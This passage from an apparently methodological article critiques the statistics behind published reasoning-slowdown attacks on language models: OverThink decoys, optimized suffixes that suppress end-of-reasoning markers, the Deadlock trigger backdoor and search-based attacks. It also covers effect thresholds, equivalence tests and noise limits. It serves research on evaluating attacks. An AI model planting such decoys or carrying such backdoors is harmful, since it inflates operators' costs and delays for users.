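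In a separate measurement by Si and colleagues on two smaller distilled models, the cat sentence multiplied mean reasoning length by 1.16 to 1.96 compared with the clean prompt, but by only 1.00 to 1.84 compared with ten random tokens. The sentence may well lengthen reasoning somewhat, but part of the increase could come from adding any text at all.

Rajeev and colleagues allow for chance when they count wrong answers. Over ten runs per question, DeepSeek-R1 answered 1.5% incorrectly without a trigger. The combined rate with triggers was three times as high, at 4.5%, but it counts a failure under any of the three triggers. If 1.5% is the failure rate of a single run and failures are independent, three runs without a trigger would include at least one failure 4.4% of the time. The distilled model's combined rate of 8.0% is also close to what three independent runs without a trigger would give.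 Failures probably cluster on hard problems, which would lower the three-run rate. The error rates for separate triggers don't give the model three chances to fail, and on DeepSeek-R1 they were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the rate without a trigger.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

When the harm is financial, the threshold follows from the amount a company is willing to lose before it acts. Suppose a service handles *N* requests a day, the attack reaches a share *q* of them, and each normally uses *L* reasoning tokens at a cost of *c* per token. If a daily loss of *B* would justify a response, the smallest mean ratio of interest is

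*r* = 1 + *B* / (*N q L c*).

A large chatbot with a fixed monthly price might handle 100 million requests a day at 2,000 reasoning tokens each. At $2 per million tokens, reasoning costs the company $400,000 a day. A backdoor that lengthened every request's reasoning by 5% would add $20,000 a day, or about $7.3 million a year. If the company would act on a loss of that size, its threshold is 1.05 times the normal reasoning length.

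A small developer with 2,000 such requests a day at $10 per million tokens spends $40 a day, so a 5% increase adds $2. If only a loss of at least $40 a day is worth investigating, the threshold is a ratio of 2. The large service would also have a high threshold if an attack affected few of its requests. If it affected 1% of them, the ratio would have to reach 6 before the loss came to $20,000 a day.

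An increase in reasoning length can cause unacceptable delays even when the added cost is too small to matter. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second and the application times out after 60 seconds of reasoning, which is 6,000 tokens. With a median of 2,000 tokens and *s* = 0.5, about 1.4% of clean runs time out. A 20% increase in length raises this to 3.3%. If the operator has promised that no more than 2% of requests will time out, an increase of about 7% is enough to reach that limit, so 7% is the smallest effect of interest.

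The threshold also depends on spare capacity. In a simple queue with one server, random arrivals and exponentially distributed processing times, the average wait is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average processing time, where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Making every request take 5% longer to process doubles the average wait if the server was busy 90% of the time, but adds only 16% if it was busy 50% of the time. Real model servers process many requests together, so these figures are only a rough guide, but their waits also grow steeply near full capacity.

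### Fixed conventions or thresholds set by use

If every paper uses a conventional threshold, such as a doubling in length, and reports how often attacked runs and clean reruns reach it, readers can compare attacks without knowing each company's costs. Researchers often don't know where someone might use an attack, and a shared threshold makes it harder for them to choose one that suits their results.

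But a conventional threshold can have little connection with harm. A common one in other fields, 0.2 standard deviations, corresponds to an increase of about 11% if a model's *s* is 0.5 and about 20% if *s* is 0.9. The less predictable model therefore gets a more lenient threshold, though an extra thousand tokens costs the same on both.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) treats differences of up to three points on a 100-point scale as negligible. It bases this limit partly on the 0.2 convention and partly on how much human annotators differ, and it also gives results for limits of five and seven points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a limit of five percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points.

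The choice of threshold can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares designs for language models, five of ten pairs counted as equivalent with a threshold of 0.02 on the training loss, and all ten did with a threshold of 0.03. A claim of harm to a particular service should use that service's threshold. For other readers, the most useful result is the estimated ratio with its interval, which they can compare with their own thresholds.

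### Tests against a threshold

An ordinary significance test checks only whether an effect differs from zero, so with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even effects far too small to matter would have been distinguishable from chance. The researchers therefore tested for equivalence.

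An **equivalence test** checks whether the true effect lies inside a range around zero. Suppose the smallest length ratio of interest is 1.20. The range is then 0.83 to 1.20 as a ratio, or −0.182 to +0.182 on the log scale. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the true log ratio is above −0.182, and the other whether it is below +0.182. If both are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can call the effect negligible. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

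A **minimum-effect test** checks whether the increase is larger than the threshold. A result passes at the 5% level if the lower end of the 90% interval is above 1.20. The table applies both tests to four invented results.

| Result | Estimated ratio | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 1.35 to 1.90 | Large enough to matter |
| B | 1.08 | 1.03 to 1.13 | Real but too small to matter |
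| C | 1.01 | 0.94 to 1.09 | Negligible, with no clear effect |
| D | 1.25 | 0.90 to 1.74 | Undecided |

Result B passes the equivalence test although its effect is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.14. Results C and D are both non-significant, but C rules out an increase of 20%, while D is compatible with a small decrease, no change or an increase of more than 70%. Reporting D as "no effect" would be a mistake, especially since its estimate of 1.25 is above the threshold.

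An increase can also be statistically significant while it remains unclear whether it is large enough to matter. The eight-question example in the section on estimates and tests gave a ratio of 1.25 and a p-value of 0.023. Its 90% interval from the paired *t*-test runs from 1.08 to 1.44, so the true ratio could be above or below 1.20.

These stronger claims need more data. With *s* = 0.5 and a true ratio of 1.5 on a single question, 24 runs on each side give 80% power to show that the ratio differs from 1, but showing that it exceeds 1.20 takes about 62. If the attack has no effect, showing that the ratio lies between 0.83 and 1.20 takes about 129 runs on each side, and narrowing the upper limit to 1.05 takes about 1,800. With only ten runs on each side, even an estimate of exactly 1.00 would have a 90% interval from about 0.69 to 1.44. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises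 the same problem with claims that compression leaves a model unchanged, since a small enough evaluation can fail to detect any change.

Experimenters who did not fix a threshold in advance can still report what their data rule out. Result C excludes, at the 5% level, an increase of more than 9%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits exclusion bounds and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. It also treats a result as inconclusive if the bound is wider than any defensible smallest effect of interest. Otherwise an experimenter could declare any result equivalent by widening the equivalence range until the result fit.

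### Checking the measurement against known effects

A study that finds no increase is more convincing if the same procedure has detected a known increase. One example is Kaplan's instrument for detecting disposition drift (changes in a model's tendencies, such as how often it refuses harmful requests). Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful answers from none to all, and measured how often the models then gave acceptable replies to test questions.

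In a null comparison, each of 40 model set-ups first answered the self-interest questions twice. These questions test whether a model seeks resources or powers it does not need. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two set-ups, the one in twenty expected by chance. The positive control, a condition expected to have an effect, was then training on entirely harmful advice. With reasoning on, this training reduced acceptable replies on self-interest by 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 17).

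Kaplan also reports that, with 30 questions, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points in the best case and 6.5 to 11 points in less favourable ones. The reasoning model showed no clear drift after training on 75% harmful advice, and the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. For some other comparisons, the data could not rule out a change of 5 points, so Kaplan reports only that the test detected no change.

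The study did not fix its equivalence bounds before the measurements. Kaplan had used 5 points as the threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments but chose it as a formal reference point only afterwards. An earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), set 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale as the smallest difference of practical interest before the main experiment. It also recorded predictions for the positive controls. Both controls lowered quality in the predicted order, but by about twice the predicted amounts. This showed that the method could detect a loss, although the earlier measurements did not predict its size well.

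Experimenters who study reasoning length can use the same design. The positive control should have an effect close to the smallest one of interest, since detecting a twentyfold increase is weak evidence that the method would detect a 20% increase. A slightly higher effort setting might work, if separate runs have established how much it lengthens reasoning. Another check, which needs no new runs, is to multiply the reasoning lengths of half the stored clean runs by 1.2 and see how often the planned test finds the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took a similar precaution by simulating its main statistics before measuring any model, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. Such a simulation checks the statistics but would not reveal a fault in the token counts.

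### Has the reasoning changed in kind?

The Excessive Reasoning Attack shows how hard it is to infer behaviour from length. Si and colleagues optimise each suffix to make the model reproduce a long target response, to make it more likely to write words that often begin sentences in long reasoning, and to make it less likely to write the markers that end its reasoning and answer.

Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in length, which was threefold over 50 questions and appeared under both decoding methods, although the paper reports no spread for the means. A random ten-token suffix gave a mean of 496 tokens on the Llama-based model, slightly fewer than the clean prompt. With sampling on, the attack raised the mean from 476 tokens to 1,437, while random tokens raised it to 528.

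Si and colleagues also argue that the suffixes cause additional reasoning paths rather than merely longer output. They cite a rise in the average number of reasoning sentences, from 31 to 88 on the Llama-based model and from 7 to 74 on a Qwen-based one. Token counts on GSM8K grew by similar factors, 3.3 and 9, so the sentence counts add little information. A model that repeated the same check many times would also write more sentences.

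They also counted the words that open each sentence, and found that "Alternatively" and "Wait" became more common on the Llama-based model. But a response with nearly three times as many sentences will usually contain more of every common opening word, so the share of sentences that begin with "Wait" would be more informative. The attack also trains its suffixes to produce such words, and a model can write "Wait" without reconsidering anything.

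Tests of the attack's separate parts are consistent with another explanation, that the model mainly stops later. With suffixes trained only on the target response, the mean length was 1,100 tokens under greedy decoding and 1,104 under sampling. Adding the goal for opening words changed these means to 1,169 and 1,095, whereas discouraging the end markers instead raised them to 1,447 and 1,184. The full combination worked best, so the opening words may still contribute.

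Readers who don't know which traces come from attacked runs would provide stronger evidence by marking where the model tries a new method, checks a step or repeats itself. Comparing attacked runs with clean runs of similar length would then show whether the attack produces a different kind of reasoning or more of the kind found in ordinary long runs. Some cases don't need such a study. Under Deadlock, the printed traces soon repeat "wait but wait" until they reach the cap. The traces that Kumar and colleagues print include explicit discussion of the decoy.

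Accuracy helps show whether the extra tokens harmed or helped the user. Under the Excessive Reasoning Attack, the Llama-based model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70% to 92% with greedy decoding. Across the paper's other seven comparisons, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 15. A company might still object to paying for three times the reasoning, but in the first case the extra tokens may have improved the answers.

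Small accuracy changes on 50 questions are weak evidence of a real change. The Deadlock backdoor alters only the trigger's embedding, so without the trigger the model should behave exactly as before. Yet one model's measured accuracy fell from 86% to 76% on 50 questions. On sets of 500, the original and backdoored models never differed by more than 3 points.

Refusals also need a separate count because they can hide an increase in length. Suppose an attack makes 30% of runs end in a 100-token refusal and doubles the rest from 1,000 tokens to 2,000. The overall ratio is 1.43, which describes neither group. Removing the refusals would give a ratio of 2 but leave out the 30% of runs that gave no answer.

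In one case from Kaplan's drift experiments, length changed but the answers did not. Placing 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt made an unmodified model use up its 8,000-token limit without answering on 55 of 790 test questions. This never happened with correct exchanges. The self-interest replies that the model did complete were as acceptable as before. Fine-tuning on correct advice also made the model run out of tokens at least once on 30% of questions, compared with 40% for harmful advice, so running out of tokens was a poor guide to what the model had learned.

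Shortening the reasoning, by contrast, could change the answers sharply. With a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable self-interest replies about 4 percentage points less often than the model trained on correct advice. Cutting the limit by more than 90%, to 256 tokens, widened the gap only to 5 points, but removing the reasoning entirely widened it to 21. For an attack that shortens reasoning, the smallest effect of interest may therefore depend more on how many tokens remain than on the length ratio.

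## What published attack results show when read by these standards

Published length ratios for slowdown attacks range from less than 1 to several hundred, and the amount of evidence behind them also varies widely. Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink on 100 questions in some experiments and on five in others. Aziz and Kibria used 100 questions for some of their attacks but dropped two others after three runs each.

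The table sorts some of these results by size. The last two columns give the ratio that noise alone would exceed in one in 40 comparisons if the experimenter ran each question once with the attack and once without.

| Result | Length ratio | Questions | Noise limit, *s* = 0.5 | Noise limit, *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink on o1, SQuAD | 46 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| OverThink on a 7B model, repeated by Aziz and Kibria | 22.8 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
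| OverThink on o1, strongest variant | 18 | 5 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| OverThink on DeepSeek-R1, weakest variant | 2.6 | 5 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| OverThink on o1, weakest variant | 2.3 | 5 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Weaker of two variants that Aziz and Kibria scaled up | 2.2 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Two variants that Aziz and Kibria dropped | 1.5 or less | 3 | 2.23 | 4.22 |
| OverThink on DeepSeek-R1, MuSR team allocation | 1.4 | 50 | 1.22 | 1.42 |

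The ratios of 18 and above far exceed both limits. Several of the smaller ones pass or fail depending on how much the model varies between runs, which most of the papers do not report.

### OverThink on 100 questions

In their largest experiment, Kumar and colleagues inserted one general-purpose decoy into the source text for 100 FreshQA questions, 100 SQuAD questions and 150 MuSR problems. They ran nine models on each question with and without the decoy. The highest ratio of reasoning length with the decoy to reasoning length without it was 46, for o1 on SQuAD, and o1 answered every SQuAD question correctly in both conditions.

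In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, clean runs averaged 162 ± 95 reasoning tokens and attacked runs averaged 7,435 ± 847. If the ± is a standard deviation over the 100 questions, the difference is about 85 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 41 to 52. If the ± is a standard error, the difference is still more than eight standard errors.

The standard deviations also show that the attack worked on nearly every question. The 100 clean runs had a mean of 162 tokens and a standard deviation of 95, so none of them could have exceeded about 1,100 tokens. If two attacked runs had been below 1,100, the standard deviation of the attacked runs would have been higher than the reported 847. At least 99 of the 100 attacked runs were therefore longer than every clean run, whatever the shape of the distribution.

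The ratio of 46 is the largest of 45 in the paper's main table, so selection may have inflated it, but with a standard error of about 6%, the inflation cannot be large. A token cap is also unlikely to have affected the result, because o1 averaged 13,555 reasoning tokens under another variant.

The experiment has no neutral-text control, so it does not separate the effect of the puzzle from the effects of the instruction and the added text. This matters little because the overall effect is so large. In Kassis's tests, a general guide to scientific rigour roughly tripled the output on one benchmark. If a harmless text did the same here, a factor of about 15 would remain unexplained.

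### The same attack at 46 times and at 6 times

On o1, the ratio was 46 on SQuAD but only 6 on two of the MuSR tasks, although the attack added nearly the same number of tokens in each case.

| Model and task | Clean | Attacked | Length ratio | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 |
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 |
| o1, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 6,600 |
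| o1, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6,360 |
| o1, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6,410 |
| Grok, SQuAD | 430 | 11,730 | 27 | 11,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1, SQuAD | 220 | 4,450 | 20 | 4,230 |

*Mean reasoning tokens, from Kumar and colleagues, rounded to the nearest ten*

Solving OverThink's decoy takes o1 about the same number of tokens whatever the user asked, so the ratio of attacked to clean reasoning length depends mostly on how short the clean reasoning was. The attack on Grok had a lower ratio than the one on o1 but added about 4,000 more tokens per question. A company estimating its losses from OverThink would do better to use the number of tokens added than the ratio.

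The choice of measure also affects which model looks most robust. Kumar and colleagues describe Mistral's reasoning model as the most robust on the two factual datasets because its ratios were lowest, at 3 on FreshQA and 13 on SQuAD. Claude 3.7 had higher ratios, at 5 and 20, but the attack added fewer tokens to its reasoning, with 1,370 on FreshQA and 2,730 on SQuAD, compared with 2,550 and 3,230 for Mistral. Mistral's ratios were lower because its clean reasoning was longer.

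Aziz and Kibria recognise the problem in one of their own results. OverThink increased the output of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, by a factor of 402. They call this a denominator artefact, because the model's clean answers averaged only 14 tokens. The same caution applies to their factor of 676 for Claude Opus 4.7. They put the cost of an attacked query at about $0.402, or roughly 16,000 output tokens at $25 per million, so the clean baseline must have been about 24 tokens.

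A token cap can also determine the numerator. On Qwen3-8B, attacked runs averaged exactly 8,192 tokens, apparently because every run reached the cap. The ratio of 24.3 is then just the cap divided by the clean mean of 337. The two distilled DeepSeek models had ratios of 22.8 and 23.3, also close to the most the cap allowed. These ratios cannot show which of the three models is most vulnerable. The nearly identical ratios for OverThink and ExtendAttack on the DeepSeek models also cannot show that the two attacks are equally strong.

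### Variants compared on five questions

Kumar and colleagues tested four variants of OverThink on o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with five FreshQA questions. The weakest variant used a decoy written to fit the page. The first version of the paper gives a ± value for every condition, so readers can redo the comparison.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Ratio of means | p-value, token counts | p-value, logarithms |
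|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 751 ± 410 | 1,711 ± 693 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 711 ± 635 | 1,868 ± 2,020 | 2.6 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The p-values come from Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two conditions to have different spreads. They assume that the ± is a standard deviation over five independent values and that the clean and attacked values are not paired. The logarithmic version also assumes log-normal lengths, so that the spread of the logarithms can be calculated from the printed figures. In that version, attacked reasoning is typically about 2.4 times as long as clean reasoning for both models, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.7 for o1 and 0.7 to 8.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

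Later versions of the paper omit the ± for the attacked runs. A reader who assumed the CV was the same with and without the attack would get p-values of about 0.03 and 0.08. The second, for DeepSeek-R1, is too low because that model varied more under attack.

If the ± is a standard error, neither result is close to significant. If it is a standard deviation over more than five runs, the evidence could be somewhat stronger. The printed figures hint at the number of runs. The single-run counts in the paper's examples are all multiples of 64, which suggests that OpenAI rounds them. All five o1 averages in the variant comparison fit an average of 15 such counts, and no smaller number of counts fits them all, which suggests three runs of each of the five questions. The averages in the test of harmless rewording (921.6, 716.8 and 588.8) fit five counts, or one run of each question.

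Running five questions three times each still gives a sample of only five questions. If DeepSeek-R1 also had three runs per question, the p-value for its token counts would be between about 0.09 and 0.28, depending on how much of the spread came from differences between questions. Treating all 15 runs as independent would wrongly lower it to about 0.05.

Pairing could change the result more. If the logarithms of the clean and attacked lengths had a correlation of 0.5 across the five questions, the p-value for DeepSeek-R1 would fall from 0.13 to about 0.08. With a correlation of 0.8, it would fall to about 0.02. With no correlation, pairing would raise the p-value to 0.17, because a paired test on five questions has fewer degrees of freedom. Kumar and colleagues could settle this by publishing the five pairs of lengths. Pairing may not be possible for o1, since its clean and attacked prompts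 probably contained different articles. A sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.0625 for either model.

The two strongest variants do not depend on these details. They used decoys from an automated search and a general template, and raised the mean to 13,555 tokens on o1 (18 times the baseline) and 7,489 on DeepSeek-R1 (10.5 times).

### Printed ratios that do not match the means

Two ratios in the February 2026 version don't match the means beside them. For the weakest variant on DeepSeek-R1, the means are 1,868 and 711, a ratio of 2.6, but the table lists 4.8. For another variant, the table lists 5.9, but the ratio of the means is 9.8. Averaging the ratios of individual questions could produce such differences, but the table's other six ratios are all ratios of means.

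The discrepancy changes which attack ranks higher. The decoy written to fit the page ranks ahead of the general-purpose decoy by the printed ratios (4.8 against 4.0), but behind it when its ratio is calculated from the means (2.6).

The large table has similar problems. It lists o4-mini's clean mean as about 100 tokens on FreshQA and 390 on SQuAD, with ratios of 9 and 36, which make sense only if the two clean means were swapped. For Claude 3.7, every token count for object placement is identical to the one for team allocation, even though most other models had inputs about 300 tokens longer on object placement. One set was probably copied by mistake. These errors do not undermine the claim that OverThink greatly lengthens reasoning, but they make the table unreliable for comparing individual models or tasks.

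### Small increases

Under attack on MuSR, DeepSeek-R1's mean reasoning length rose from 380 to 710 tokens on murder mysteries (a ratio of 1.9), from 310 to 630 on object placement (2.0) and from 440 to 600 on team allocation (1.4). Each task had 50 problems. The first two ratios exceed the noise limit even if *s* is 0.9. The third exceeds it if *s* is 0.5 but not if *s* is 0.9.

A few runs could account for these increases. On SQuAD, the decoy added about 4,200 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If solving the decoy took as many tokens on MuSR, two of the 50 team-allocation runs would be enough to raise the mean by 160 tokens, even if the decoy had no effect on the other 48. Four runs would explain the rise on either of the other tasks. The attack would then succeed completely on a few problems and fail on most, rather than lengthen every run by 40%. The share of runs above 2,000 tokens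 would distinguish the two cases.

The length ratio also excludes the answer, which customers pay for too. On team allocation, the attack shortened DeepSeek-R1's answers from 760 tokens to 410. It lengthened the reasoning by 36%, but reasoning and answer together fell 16%, from about 1,200 tokens to 1,010.

Several smaller claims in the paper rest on less evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested the automated search without their general template and found a ratio of 1.47, which they describe as an increase over the baseline. With one run of each of five questions and *s* = 0.5, noise would produce a change of at least that factor, in either direction, about 22% of the time.

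The paper also reports tests of altered images on GPT-5. A plain picture of an apple produced 576 reasoning tokens, and four pictures with added visual material produced between 1,024 and 1,664. If each count comes from one run and the additions had no effect, the plain picture would still have the shortest reasoning of the five one time in five. The paper's later set of 15 plain and 15 altered images is a better basis for a claim about image attacks, if the comparison covers all 30.

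### Variants dropped after three runs

Aziz and Kibria designed four new variants to test whether an attacker could evade their detector. They tried two of them three times each, saw ratios of 1.5 or less, and did not test them further. They scaled the other two up to 100 questions and measured ratios of 11.9 and 2.2.

Three runs are too few to show that a variant is weak. With three clean and three attacked runs, a measured ratio of 1.5 and an estimated *s* of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true ratio extends from about 0.5 to 4.7. Even if the experimenters knew *s*, it would extend from 0.7 to 3.3. A variant with a true ratio of 2.2, the same as the weaker variant the experimenters kept, would produce a measured ratio of 1.5 or less about one time in six.

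Aziz and Kibria dropped two weak-looking variants after short pilots, which is a reasonable way to save computing time. But they also use the pilots as negative controls, and conclude that changes which remove the repetition their detector looks for also remove the attack's effect. Six runs of two variants cannot support a claim about all such changes. The model did answer correctly in the pilots, which is useful evidence about those runs.

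An experimenter would need about 21 runs on each side to show that a variant's ratio is below 2.2 when its true value is 1.5, with 80% power in a one-sided test. This assumes the effect is the same on every question. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the true ratio approaches 2.2.

The ratio of 2.2 from the scaled-up test is a real increase, but its size is uncertain. Aziz and Kibria give 95% intervals for their detection rates but none for their length ratios. Their clean and attacked questions also came from separate parts of SQuAD, so the runs cannot be paired by question. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the ratio, but differences between questions add noise. If log length had a standard deviation of 0.8 across all runs and questions, with 200 clean and 100 attacked runs, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.8 to 2.7. The paper describes the increase as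 a low-amplification slowdown, although 2.2 would exceed the smallest effect of interest for many services.

### Attacks that come out of a search

*Inducing Overthink*, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports increases of up to 26.1 times on the MATH benchmark. They attacked DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with identical temperature and decoding settings. Three authors work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, as the paper discloses.

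The study compares the results of its automated search with ordinary problems from three datasets and with problems from which earlier researchers had deliberately removed a necessary premise. Removing a premise also tends to make models reason too long, so the second comparison is the more demanding control. It tests whether the search finds anything stronger than a known, hand-made way to cause overthinking.

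Neither set of control problems went through the same search. Because the genetic algorithm scores each candidate on a single response, luck may account for much of the winner's score. The best of 1,000 candidates with no real effect on length would typically show a fivefold increase if *s* = 0.5 and about an 18-fold increase if *s* = 0.9. A ratio of 26 is above both, but not far enough above 18 to rely on the search score alone. Fresh runs of the winning problem would remove the doubt.

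The search also produces new problems instead of adding text to existing ones, so an attacked problem has no exact clean counterpart. The 26.1 figure therefore comes from comparing different problems and includes any difference in their ordinary difficulty. It is also the paper's highest result, and a typical result would be more informative about the method.

The transfer experiments avoid part of this bias. They gave large commercial models problems that had been evolved on a small open model. The commercial models' responses were not used to select the problems, so luck in the original runs cannot inflate the lengths of those responses. If the experimenters report every problem they transferred, not just the ones that worked best, these results are better evidence than the search scores.

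The paper also claims that scoring candidates on both length and signs of hesitation works significantly better than scoring on length alone. Supporting that claim requires several independent searches with each scoring method, because it compares two search procedures.

ReasoningBomb also queries models repeatedly during its search, so fresh runs matter for it as well. CODE plants contradictions in retrieved documents, and the most informative control for it is a document of the same length whose added statements agree with one another. BadThink, which Aziz and Kibria list among the attacks that use triggers or backdoors, should be tested with the four-condition comparison of backdoored and untrained models.

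### "A tenfold effect needs no test"

A significance test would add nothing to the main OverThink result, an increase from 162 to 7,435 reasoning tokens. The attacked and clean runs barely overlap, so no reasonable choice of test would change the conclusion.

Three clean runs and three attacked runs are enough for this argument, because a tenfold difference between them exceeds the noise limit even when *s* is 0.9. A single pair is less convincing. With *s* = 0.5, the second of two clean runs is at least ten times as long as the first about once in 1,800 comparisons, but with *s* = 0.9 this happens about once in 28.

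The content of the reasoning can make even a single pair of runs convincing. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question with a clean document and with a poisoned one. It took 11 seconds with the clean document and 93 with the poisoned one, and the displayed reasoning showed it working on the decoy in the poisoned document. That reasoning is stronger evidence of an attack than the 8.4-fold difference in time.

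A single run can produce a large mean increase. If four of five attacked runs have the usual length and the fifth gets stuck in a loop and runs 50 times as long, the mean ratio is 10.8. The attack may have done nothing, since ordinary prompts sometimes cause loops too. A tenfold mean increase is therefore enough without a formal test only if the individual runs, or at least their spread, show that most of them became longer. OverThink's first version provides this evidence for o1 on SQuAD.

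A large main effect also does not validate the smaller comparisons in the same paper. Kumar and colleagues point out that decoys optimised on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, more than the 10.5-fold increase from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Both increases are real, but with one run of each of five questions and *s* = 0.5, two equally strong attacks would differ by at least this much about two times in three. The result shows that the attack transfers, but not that o1's decoys are better.

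The test of o1's effort settings has the same weakness. The ratio was 14.3 at low effort, 9.7 at medium and 12.6 at high. With only five questions, noise would produce a gap about as large as the one between low and medium, so the figures do not show that low effort makes the model more vulnerable. The number of added tokens rose with effort, from about 4,600 to 6,600 to 9,400, and that may be the more useful pattern to test again.

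The argument is weakest for defences, because a good defence should leave only a small effect. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter irrelevant text from the context before the target model saw it. With the decoy written to fit the page, mean reasoning length was 454 tokens after filtering, compared with 544 on clean prompts. They conclude that filtering largely removes the increase, but that a substantial one, to 820 tokens, remains after paraphrasing. If these tests also used five questions, 454 and 820 are both within the noise around 544. The table gives no result for this variant on MuSR without a defence, so it does not show how large the increase was to begin with.

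Ranking attacks by their published ratios is unreliable for the same reasons, even when every attack works. OverThink's ratio of 46 is for reasoning tokens on short factual questions. Aziz and Kibria got 22.8 when they repeated the same attack, which is close to the maximum their token cap allowed. The ratio of 26.1 in *Inducing Overthink* is for output on mathematics problems. A fair ranking would require running all the attacks on the same models and questions, with the same cap, and reporting the tokens each one adds with an interval for every difference.
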